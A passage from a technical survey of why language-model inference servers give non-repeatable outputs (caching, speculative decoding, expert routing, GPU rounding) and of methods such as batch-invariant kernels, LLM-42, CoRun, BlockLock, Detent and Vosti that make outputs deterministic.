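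Thinking Machines give an example with 128 tokens and a kernel that processes them in blocks of 32. If all 128 go through in one pass, they make four full blocks. If 80 of them are already in the KV cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the cached tokens make blocks of 32, 32 and 16, and the 48 new ones make blocks of 32 and 16. The kernel then produces five subtotals instead of four, and tokens 81 to 96 share a block with tokens 97 to 112 instead of tokens 65 to 80.

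Several ordinary features move these boundaries. *Chunked prefill* splits a long prompt into pieces so that other users don't have to wait for all of it. *Prefix caching* keeps the keys and values of a prompt's opening and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Decoding moves the boundary with every token. Xin and colleagues point out that the keys are grouped differently for a request with 100 tokens of prefill and 50 of decode than for one with 150 tokens of prefill. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists SGLang's prefix cache and changing batches among the reasons SGLang's outputs vary at temperature 0.

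These effects are hard to measure on a busy server. In one example from *Exact on Paper*, a model solved a word problem correctly in three runs, with the answer 26. With prefix caching on, its text was the same for the first 46% of the characters, then included one extra word, and ended with the answer 13. The change may have come from the batch rather than the cache, because reordering the requests changes answers about as often as turning on caching does.

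One way to isolate the cause is to repeat the comparison with batch-invariant kernels, which the next section describes. With these kernels, prefix caching and chunked prefill changed no tokens in 3,380 answers, so they had previously altered answers only by changing the order of addition. FP8 weights still changed graded results about as often as before. The other way is to send requests one at a time, as Patodiya did.

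### Prefix caching in a multi-step task

Prefix caching matters most for agents, programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal. An agent resends its entire transcript at every step, so nearly all of each prompt is already cached. Patodiya's tasks took about ten requests each. With caching off, the outputs repeated exactly. Patodiya then switched caching on, changed nothing else, and counted the tasks in which the model's output differed from the uncached run.

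| Weights of Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp | Tasks changed, default settings | Tasks changed, average of ten random task orders | Median change in the gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 |

In vLLM with 16-bit weights, caching changed the outputs in 62.5% of tasks for the same model and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The first difference typically appeared within the first four requests, so it could affect several later ones.

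Compressed weights could make the effect worse by producing more near-ties or by making the rounding differences larger. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, but caching changed the gap between the top two logits by 4.9 times as much. Patodiya then expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file, which barely altered their values, and ran it with the 16-bit kernels. Caching now changed 33.4% of the tasks, compared with 81.9% for the 4-bit version on the same task orders. So most of the effect came from the arithmetic rather than the rounded weights. The kernels for compressed weights round the values passed between layers to 8 bits, which can turn a tiny difference into a full rounding step. They also switch to a different method when a pass covers more than eight tokens. Patodiya's tests do not show which of these matters more.

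Repeating a run with caching on can also give different results. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations and selects the one that best matches a new prompt. Its contents depend on everything the server has done before. When Patodiya repeated the 80 tasks with this cache on, 31 changed. With it off, only the first task changed. That task started with an empty prefix cache in the first run, but in the second run the cache still held data from the first.

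Cached serving is still repeatable if the cache starts in the same state. Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each of 100 mathematics problems, in three sessions for each number format, and every cached answer repeated exactly. The uncached answers also repeated exactly, but they differed from the cached answers on 2 problems with 16-bit weights and 43 with 4-bit weights. The request and the cache together determine the output, so a customer who sends the same request twice can get a different answer if the cache has changed.

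Anyone who repeats this test should check that the cache is in the intended state. The llama.cpp command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place. Patodiya noticed this from the number of cached tokens listed with each response. The version of vLLM in the study didn't list that number even when its cache was working, and only the server's log showed that cached tokens were being reused.

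### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* speeds up generation by using a faster method to guess the next few tokens. The model scores all the guesses in one pass, and the software keeps those before the first one that differs from the model's own choice. In exact arithmetic, the text is the same as without guessing. On a GPU, though, a pass over five tokens may use a different kernel from a pass over one, so the text may differ.

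Khan and Kumar R tested this with one request at a time on Qwen3-0.6B, checking four guesses per pass. Of 150 outputs, 90 changed within 128 tokens, while repeating ordinary decoding changed none of 60. They also compared the logits from passes over one to six tokens at 2,459 positions. Passes over two and three tokens always matched bit for bit, as did passes over four, five and six. Passes over one token never matched any of the others. Since the number of guesses can vary from step to step, one answer may mix results from several kernels.

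The wide pass also stores its rounding differences in the KV cache. To separate the two effects, Khan and Kumar R used teacher forcing and counted the positions, out of 5,253, where the model's top choice changed. It changed at 40 positions when a wide pass read a cache written one token at a time, and at 42 when a one-token pass read a cache written by wide passes. Going back to ordinary decoding for the close calls therefore hardly helped, and 58 of 100 outputs still differed, compared with 61 with no correction. When they first rebuilt the generated part of the cache one token at a time, no outputs differed. The same effect probably occurred with Patodiya's agents, because their caches held values from decoding that an uncached run would compute in prefill. A diagnostic test should therefore start again from an empty cache, because switching a feature off halfway through an answer leaves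 the values it has already written in the cache.

### Expert routing

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. If $K$ is the set of chosen experts, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{e \in K} w_e\, f_e(x)$$

where $f_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $w_e$ is the weight that the router gives it. If rounding swaps the experts in eighth and ninth place, one of the eight terms in the sum becomes the output of a different network. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this as an amplifier, since a tiny numerical difference can change the path of the computation. A near-tie between tokens matters only at the end of the forward pass, but a near-tie between experts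 can occur in any of these layers.

Routing can also make a request's output depend on the contents of other requests in the same batch. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. If 1,024 tokens each choose eight of 128 experts, an expert receives 64 tokens on average, and the system might set a limit of 80. An expert that has reached its limit processes no more tokens, and which tokens it leaves out can depend on the other requests in the batch. Training systems use such limits. *RankLane* (2026) notes that skipping a token's expert when the model is in use changes the output, and *DiFR* lists capacity limits among the reasons why a token's experts can depend on other users' requests.

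This would be a change in the function itself, which more precise arithmetic would not remove. The experimenter can easily tell it from a batch-size effect by replacing the neighbours' text with other text of the same length. The kernels should stay the same, as they did in Cankaya's tests, so a large change in the output suggests a capacity limit.

### Request order, restarts and compiled code

Some differences appear only after a restart. Ronan's larger study ran Qwen3-4B on 2,244 questions on four types of GPU, using a vLLM mode that receives all the requests at once. Restarting with the questions in the same order changed at most 0.013% of the graded answers on three of the GPU types. Shuffling the questions changed 3.7% to 4.6%, about as much as the busy servers disagreed in the smaller study.

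Deleting the *compile cache* had a similar effect, changing up to 4.7%. When vLLM starts, it compiles parts of the model into code for the local GPU and saves the result in this cache for the next start. A fresh compilation may select different kernels, as Cooper and colleagues saw when they repeated a kernel search on one GPU. On one of the four GPUs, the GB300, outputs still depended on the compile cache after Ronan switched on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, so load can't fully explain the differences there. An operator who wants to repeat a run should keep the compile cache along with the weights.

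The fourth GPU, a consumer RTX 5080, changed 2.7% of its answers after a plain restart. *Exact on Paper* reports that restarts changed 1.4% of the graded answers and a quarter of the texts on another consumer card, an RTX 5070 Ti. Other jobs were sharing that card. One possible reason is that a shared card has a different amount of free memory at each start. vLLM interrupts requests when memory runs short, and each interruption changes the batches that follow. In this test, there were about 1,900 interruptions per run.

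The number of changed answers also varied between restarts. In *Exact on Paper*, one pair of the three restarts differed on 25 of the 3,380 graded answers, and another pair differed on 62. An automatic check that used the pair that differed least as its baseline rejected the remaining run, although its configuration had not changed. A baseline for a busy server therefore needs at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order.

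The size of a difference can also help identify its cause. In Cankaya's comparisons, the number format changed the results most, followed by the attention kernel and the type of GPU, while batch size and the choice between prefill and decode had some of the smallest effects. If the logits on a single server differ by much more than a change in batch size would cause, the operator should check whether an update or a default has changed the number format or the attention kernel.

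| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Grades change but the saved texts are identical | Random grader | Score the same texts twice |
| A request sent alone, with caching off, differs when repeated | Atomic additions | Switch to another kernel and repeat |
| Outputs repeat when sent alone but vary under load | Tile sizes and splits that depend on the batch | Keep one request fixed and change only the number of neighbours |
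| A request's position in the batch matters | Stream-K or a similar kernel | Move the request within a batch of constant size |
| The neighbours' text matters | Limits on expert capacity | Replace their text with other text of the same length, and log skipped tokens |
| Long prompts vary more than short ones, even when sent alone | Chunked prefill | Process the whole prompt in one piece |
| The first run after a restart differs from later ones | Prefix cache or stored conversations | Turn off each cache separately, and check the count of cached tokens |
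| Output changes when the server guesses ahead | Speculative decoding | Turn guessing off and start again from an empty cache |
| Output changes after a reinstallation or a cleared disk | Compile cache | Start twice from the same saved cache, then once from an empty one |

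## Making a server's outputs independent of its load

A server that handles one request at a time gives outputs that don't depend on its load, but it wastes most of the GPU's capacity. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second with ten requests in progress and 931 with eleven, so the extra request did not slow the others. Operators therefore want to keep batching requests without letting the batch affect the results. Some methods fix the order of addition inside each kernel, others control which batches or kernels process a request, and one lets the results vary and corrects them afterwards.

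### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines introduced batch-invariant kernels for language models in September 2025. In these kernels, the order of addition for each result must not depend on the batch size. The order may still depend on the length of the sum, which is the same every time a given request runs. Operations that treat each value separately have no long sums and need no change, so only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention have to be made batch-invariant.

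RMSNorm is the step that rescales a token's $n$ values between layers:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}\; g_i$$

where $g_i$ is a weight. The only sum is the one over the squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's row of values to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows in turn, which leaves every sum as it was. If there are only four rows, a standard kernel would split each of them among several cores. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle, which usually costs little because such a small job finishes quickly anyway.

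For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiles a single kernel, with one tile size, one tensor-core instruction and no split-K, and uses it for every batch. The slowdown is greatest for small batches, which have too few tiles to occupy every core. In the company's test, the kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

Other groups measured larger losses. For one matrix shape from Llama 3.1 8B, Gond and colleagues got at most 194 trillion operations per second from the Thinking Machines kernel and 527 trillion from cuBLAS. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CORUN* that the gap was widest for long sums with few outputs, where batch-invariant multiplication took up to 36 times as long as the standard kernel. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to other matrix shapes and GPUs.

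Attention needs two changes. The first is to write the new tokens' keys and values into the KV cache before the kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list. In the earlier example of 128 tokens, the kernel then splits the tokens into four blocks of 32 whether or not 80 of them were already cached.

The second change is to fix the split size in split-KV, which attention can't easily do without when a few requests have very long texts. With a size of 256, the batch-invariant kernel divides a cache of 1,000 entries into splits of 256, 256, 256 and 232 whatever the server's load, instead of switching between, say, four splits of 250 and two of 500.

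The kernel needs a fixed split size, because a fixed number of splits would still let the grouping change with the number of tokens processed together. Suppose the kernel always used four splits. When the server processes the 1,000th token by itself, the splits end at entries 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. When it processes that token in one pass with 200 later ones, the list has 1,200 entries and the splits end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, so the kernel groups the 1,000th token's sum differently. With splits of 256 entries, the boundaries for that token fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and the kernel ignores the entries after the token.

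To measure the overall slowdown, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests, each for about 100 tokens, to a one-GPU server running Qwen3-8B. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than standard vLLM.

Much of the demand for these kernels comes from reinforcement learning. Serving software generates answers, and training software recomputes their token probabilities and updates the model. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the model is in effect being trained on answers from a slightly different model. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless a correction term compensated for the mismatch. With bitwise identical probabilities, training ran smoothly without the correction.

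### The modes in SGLang and vLLM

LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, released a deterministic mode based on these kernels less than two weeks later. It also had to change the scheduler, because chunked prefill can cut a prompt in the middle of a split. For example, with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass, and splits of 2,048 tokens, SGLang would normally fill the first pass with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. That cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second split, and its position depends on the length of the first prompt, which may belong to another user. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the split size, so the first pass includes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt.

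The mode also changes seeded sampling, because PyTorch's standard sampling function can give the same request different random draws when the batch changes. SGLang instead hashes the seed to get a noise value $g_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest $z_i + g_i$. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly its softmax probability $p_i$. The noise depends on the request's own seed, not on the other requests in the batch.

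Xin and colleagues found that this protection can fail. Seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the same batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. The outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling.

Operators turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. The project's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the mode a beta feature. It runs on Nvidia GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 and later generations), on three generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs, and on Intel GPUs, where it requires attention kernels written in the language Triton. The page's list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, GPT-OSS, many versions of Qwen3, and Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3.

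vLLM's mode reaches beyond the three main operations. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model, normally use atomic additions in vLLM. In batch-invariant mode, the software divides those sums into eight fixed pieces and adds them in a fixed order. When several GPUs share a layer, it fixes the order in which their partial results are added. On recent Nvidia GPUs, it also runs many BF16 models without vLLM's usual compilation step, which may remove the dependence on the compile cache that Ronan found.

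How much both modes slow the server depends heavily on the load. In LMSYS's tests with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster sets of attention kernels. Xin and colleagues measured median latency 39% to 49% above standard SGLang for Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. With larger models on four GPUs, the time per output token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard time in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM. At the top of those ranges, requests arrived faster than the slower server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. A single decoding step in SGLang took only 1.4 to 2.0 times as long.

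### Two attention kernels that agree

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a way to keep more of the speed. DeepSeek's engineers gave up split-KV and had one core compute attention for a whole sequence, which guarantees the same order of addition in every batch. Because cores work in waves, this can leave many of them idle. If 130 sequences of equal length need one core each on a GPU with 108 cores, the first wave uses every core and the second uses only 22, leaving 86 idle.

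DeepSeek solves this by running the last, partly filled wave with a second kernel that splits each sequence across several cores. The engineers designed it to add numbers in the same order as the first kernel, so the two give bitwise identical results. DeepSeek-AI calls the remaining overhead negligible.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most places. It reports that its optimised kernels match or beat standard split-K in most of the main cases. This suggests that much of the slowdown in SGLang and vLLM comes from unoptimised kernels rather than from batch invariance itself. But few operators can write kernels for one model family, as DeepSeek did.

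### LLM-42: decode first, check afterwards

Batch-invariant modes slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. When one of the eleven requests in Gond and colleagues' test needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to its deterministic kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 tokens per second in the same test.

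LLM-42 relies on a property of most standard kernels that Gond and colleagues call *position invariance*. A request gets the same result in any row of a batch, as long as the total size of the batch stays the same. This is weaker than batch invariance, because the result may still change with the batch size. A server can use position-invariant kernels to produce repeatable results if it always gives them batches of the same total size.

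LLM-42 generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and then checks them in a pass of fixed size:

1. The server processes the prompt of a protected request separately from other prompts, so the first output token $T_0$ is repeatable.
2. It generates a few candidate tokens in the normal, changing batch. Suppose there are three.
3. It feeds $T_0$ and the candidates through the model again in one pass, whose size never changes. This gives the verified tokens $T_1$ to $T_4$.
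4. If all three candidates match $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, the server keeps them and adds $T_4$. If the second candidate differs, the server keeps $T_1$ and $T_2$, discards the rest, and continues from there.

Users see only verified tokens, and each check yields at least one new token, so generation can't get stuck. The server also overwrites the keys and values from the fast pass with those from the check. Without this step, rounding differences in the cache could alter later tokens, as they did in Khan and Kumar R's tests of speculative decoding.

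Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently. A check of a few tokens takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, while a check of 512 tokens takes only 0.05. But a longer stretch is more likely to contain a mismatch, and each mismatch then means discarding more work. Gond and colleagues had to recompute about 7% of tokens with checks of 32 tokens and 46% with checks of 256. They therefore check short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

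How well this works depends on the share of protected requests and on the model. Using checks of 64 tokens, Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of fast-path tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that rounding sometimes changes the choice of experts in the mixture-of-experts model.

Published comparisons differ on how LLM-42 performs against other methods when every request needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One reason may be that the competing modes have become faster. Xin and colleagues report that SGLang's deterministic mode runs 1.76 times as fast on their newer version of SGLang as on the version that LLM-42 uses. LLM-42's advantage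 is therefore clearest when few requests need deterministic output. It can't reuse cached prefixes between requests, or between the turns of one conversation, so it is a poor fit for agents.

### CoRun and BlockLock: keep the batch the same shape

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, also uses position-invariant kernels, but it controls the size of the work from the start, so it doesn't need a check afterwards. It processes each prompt alone. During generation, it keeps the batch size fixed (256 in their tests) by filling empty places with dummy tokens, and it switches off split-KV because split-KV isn't position-invariant. It also ties each request's random draws to the request rather than to its row in the batch.

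A request's output stays the same when the other requests, its row in the batch or the order of arrival change, provided the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs per layer stay fixed. The researchers prove this by induction. The prompt runs alone, so the first logits and cache are always the same. If the cache and text match before a step, a batch of fixed size gives the same logits, and the request's own random draw then gives the same token, so the cache and text also match after the step. The proof assumes that the kernels are position-invariant, which the researchers tested by running 32 prompts alone and in a batch of 32 on each of three large models. All tokens and log-probabilities matched, but the outputs were at most eight tokens long.

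CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The smallest gains came from a workload with a few very long answers, because the server had to keep running all 256 places in the batch while one request finished. With a single request in progress, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 places. CoRun suits large jobs that keep the batch full, such as benchmark runs and reinforcement learning.

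*BlockLock* still processes prompts from different requests together. In its main version, BlockLock-Rows, the operator fixes the number of requests in a batch and sorts prompts into length classes, whose widths are multiples of 64 tokens. The server pads every prompt to the width of its class, so the other prompts' texts and lengths can change within the class without changing the size of the table the kernels process. The other version, BlockLock-Pack, puts all prompts in one long row with the protected request at the end, and a dummy segment fills any unused positions. For example, if two prompts of 180 and 192 tokens share a row of 384 positions, the dummy segment fills the other 12. The server then generates an answer only for the protected request, which suits an occasional audit.

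With batches of four and 64 output tokens per request, BlockLock-Rows took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM but less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Padding adds more time when prompt lengths vary widely. In a group of four code-editing requests, it made BlockLock-Rows 44% slower than standard batching.

BlockLock works only if the kernels are run-to-run deterministic, and its developers found that some commonly used ones aren't. On an H100, the default attention kernels from cuDNN, another Nvidia library, gave different outputs when the same request ran alone several times. At step 280, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and the top two tokens swapped. Every run matched when those kernels were switched off. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a different batch size, and the tests covered no mixture-of-experts models.

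### Detent: hide the batch from kernel selection

Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give a request the same result in any batch, as long as their settings stay the same. The batch affects the result only because the server uses it to choose the kernel and its settings. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the values that choice depends on.

To find these values, a programmer writes the server's selection rules as a small program, and a solver traces how information about the batch passes through it. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama 3.1 70B, the program contains 8,076 values and makes 26 choices, three of which depend on the batch. The solver then finds the smallest set of values that, once fixed, cuts every path from the batch to those three choices, and here that set has three values. Measuring all 18,472 configurations of the kernel instead would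 have occupied four GPUs for nearly five days.

A second program then tries permitted settings on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the fastest, which takes 10 to 20 minutes. With settings tuned for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard servers. But when Xin and colleagues used settings tuned for short chats to serve long documents on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one workload took 4.17 times as long as it did with settings tuned for it.

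Detent can't protect a server that converts a whole batch to FP8 with a single scale computed from the batch's values at run time, which is a common method. One unusually large value in one request can then change the rounding for every request in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because their input already depends on the other requests. The server needs a separate scale for each token, or scales that the operator fixes in advance.

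### Testing a deterministic mode

A developer may call a mode deterministic after testing only some of the ways a server can vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism in a way that covers all of them. The definition holds fixed the weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. The system is then deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (the seed, for example) get bitwise identical logits and the same tokens at every output position that both reach.

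The definition refers only to outputs, so it applies however the server batches, splits or caches the work. It doesn't require the outputs to be correct, so a server that returned zero for every logit would satisfy it.

Qin and colleagues turned the definition into four tests, each of which compares complete sets of logits bit for bit:

1. Batch: run 32 prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders (296 comparisons).
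2. Chunks: process 18 prompts in one piece and in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens (90 comparisons).
3. Prefill and decode: generate an answer one token at a time, then feed the same tokens to a separate server as a prompt, and compare the logits at each position (384 comparisons).
4. Prefix: process a prompt from an empty cache and again after another request has filled the cache with the same opening text (14 comparisons).

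The tests covered vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200, with two attention backends (interchangeable sets of attention kernels). On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching results in every comparison with both backends, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with FlashAttention-3. With the Triton backend, SGLang's mode gave matching results in all the batch and chunk tests but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode.

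On Gemma 3 4B, none of the four configurations passed a single category:

| Mode and attention backend | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Prefix (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
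| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Many layers of Gemma 3 use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to only a limited number of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 decides whether it needs to apply the window based on a length limit for the whole batch, and that decision also changes its tile sizes. A long request can therefore change the rounding of a short one in the same batch. The Triton backends in SGLang and vLLM had other problems. SGLang's backend uses different algorithms for prefill and decode. In vLLM's backend, the way the server divides the prompt determines which empty blocks the kernel visits, and visiting one can affect later rounding.

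Qin and colleagues don't call these differences bugs, because a mode's developers may never have intended it to cover them. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. According to vLLM's page, the project leaves out the comparison between prefill and decode for one Granite model with sliding windows. Still, a user who switched on either mode for Gemma 3 would not get what the mode's name suggests.

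Earlier tests of the same modes had gone well. LMSYS ran SGLang's mode on Qwen3-8B with three attention backends, including Triton, and the outputs were identical within each set of 50 trials. That test compared texts, not logits, and ran Triton with the prefix cache off. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B when they varied the neighbours, the row and the amount of cached text. They compared the bits of the first 16 log-probabilities but didn't test Gemma 3. A pass on one model and backend is weak evidence about another, so operators should test the model and backend they plan to use.

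The choice of prompts matters too. Qin and colleagues picked lengths close to the points where a server changes its behaviour, such as the chunk size or the attention window size. An operator who offers seeded sampling should add a test with greedy neighbours, because Xin and colleagues found SGLang's gap in that case. Comparing prefill with decode is especially important if someone will later check outputs by feeding them through the model in one pass.

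### What Vosti proves

Tests can't cover every batch and cache state. Qin and colleagues wrote a serving program, Vosti, and a computer-checkable proof that it satisfies their definition.

One part of the proof covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. It shows that every key and value in the cache equals, bit for bit, what the model would compute for the same opening text with an empty cache. This is true when the server starts, and the proof shows that no step can make it false. To keep it true, Vosti compares the actual tokens before it reuses part of the cache, and it never writes to a part that several requests share. The logits at each step therefore depend only on the request's own tokens.

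The other part covers the kernels. An analysis program compares two runs of the same kernel, such as one with a request in a batch and one with that request alone. It checks that both runs apply the same operations in the same order to equal inputs. This holds for matrix multiplication because the tile sizes depend on the weights' dimensions, not on the number of tokens. If Vosti has no approved settings for a kernel, it does not run or look for a faster alternative.

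Qin and colleagues' proof assumes that the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, the analysis program, and the link between the two parts of the proof are all correct. The attention proof also assumes that all values are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. Zero times infinity isn't zero, so an infinite value in an entry that the kernel is supposed to ignore could still affect the output. The proof doesn't show that the model's answers are computed correctly, and it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or the use of several GPUs.

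Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but processed prompts more slowly. In a simulated agent workload, where generation took most of the time, it finished sessions 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's mode. SGLang's deterministic mode and both standard servers were faster than Vosti.

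### Choosing a method

Someone who needs to reproduce only a few outputs can send the requests one at a time from an empty cache, with no special kernels. For a busy server, the choice of method depends mainly on how many requests need reproducible outputs and how steady the traffic is. The overheads below come from different models, GPUs and loads, so small differences between them mean little.

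| Method | Suits | Measured cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Most requests need protection, and the model passes the four tests | 34% more time on average in LMSYS's tests | Larger slowdowns under heavy load; mixed sampling settings |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Models and GPUs on its tested lists | More than twice the latency in *BlockLock*'s tests | Beta feature; larger slowdowns under heavy load |
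| LLM-42 | A small share of requests needs protection | 2% less output with one protected request in eleven | No reuse of cached prefixes; many rejected tokens with mixture-of-experts models |
| CoRun | Large jobs that keep the batch full | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's mode | Slow when few requests are in progress |
| BlockLock-Rows | Groups of fixed size with similar prompt lengths | 5% to 7% more time than standard vLLM | Fixed batch size; not tested on mixture-of-experts models |
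| Detent | Steady traffic on one or more GPUs | 4% to 17% more time per token than standard servers | Needs selection rules written for each kernel, and new tuning when traffic changes |
| Vosti | One GPU, a supported model, and a need for proof | Faster generation than vLLM's mode, slower than SGLang's | No mixture-of-experts models; slow prompt processing |

For most operators, the built-in modes are the natural first choice because they need only one setting, and the four tests quickly show whether they work for a given model. If a model with sliding windows fails, changing the attention backend may help a little, but neither backend was enough on Gemma 3. Gemma 3 did pass with Vosti, and the outputs of BlockLock's protected requests also stayed identical.

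Each of these methods makes a single server's outputs repeatable, but two servers with the same weights can still give different outputs. For example, a server in SGLang's deterministic mode and one running Detent, both on the same type of GPU and with outputs that don't depend on load, can produce different texts because their kernels add numbers in different orders. Even two Detent servers can differ if their operators tuned them for different traffic. The method and its settings are part of the execution environment $E$. Anyone who wants to reproduce an output later should record them with the weight hash, along with the software version, the attention backend, and any fixed batch size or tuned values.

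## Finding the cause across GPUs and software versions

Cankaya ran the same 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU products, in FP16 and one request at a time. Each product gave identical results in all ten runs, but some products differed from others. Cankaya compared the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The table gives the L2 distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

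| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.496 | | |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 |

A100s in different mountings matched exactly, as in Cankaya's other tests, and so did two versions of the H100 and the H200. Manufacturing differences between cards don't matter because Nvidia sells every A100 with the same number of working cores, 108 of the 128 on the full chip, and those cores have identical circuits. Differences in output between products come from their arithmetic circuits and from the software, which often uses different kernels for different GPUs.

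### How tensor cores round

Nvidia and AMD don't publish the exact arithmetic of the circuits that multiply matrices, so researchers work it out by feeding in special inputs. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, built a simulator this way and compared it with real GPUs on more than a million random inputs per instruction. Apart from the encoding of some "not a number" results, every bit matched. For 16-bit inputs, an Nvidia tensor core works as follows:

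1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other numbers to line up with that exponent and cuts off any bits beyond a fixed number of binary places.
4. It adds the shifted numbers exactly.
5. It converts the result to FP32, again cutting off the bits that don't fit.

Since the fourth step is exact, the order of the products within one pass through these steps makes no difference. The result depends on how many products the core adds at once and how many places it keeps. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, measured both:

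| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products at once | 16-bit inputs: places kept | FP8 inputs: products at once | FP8 inputs: places kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | none | none |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | none | none |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

The A100 lines up its eight products and the running total in a window of 26 bits, with two before the binary point and 24 after it. The window needs two bits before the point because the product of two numbers between 1 and 2 can be almost 4.

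Suppose one product is 1 and four others are each $2^{-25}$. The A100 keeps 24 binary places, so it cuts off all four small products and returns 1. The H100 keeps 25, so the small products add up to $2^{-23}$ and it returns $1 + 2^{-23}$, the next FP32 number above 1.

The newer GPU isn't always more accurate, though. For example, if 16 products include $2^{26}$ and $-2^{26}$ among the first eight, a single 1 among the last eight, and zeros elsewhere, their exact total is 1. The A100 adds the first eight and gets 0, then adds the other eight and gets 1. The H100 adds all 16 at once and returns 0, because the 1 is too small to keep next to $2^{26}$.

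Equal products can lead to different rounding when their factors differ. In one of Khattak and Mikaitis's tests on the V100, the largest product was 2.25 and two others were $2^{-23}$. The small products were kept in the sum when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but were lost when it came from 1 × 2.25, because 2.25 has a larger exponent than 1.5 and the tensor core aligned all the products to that larger exponent.

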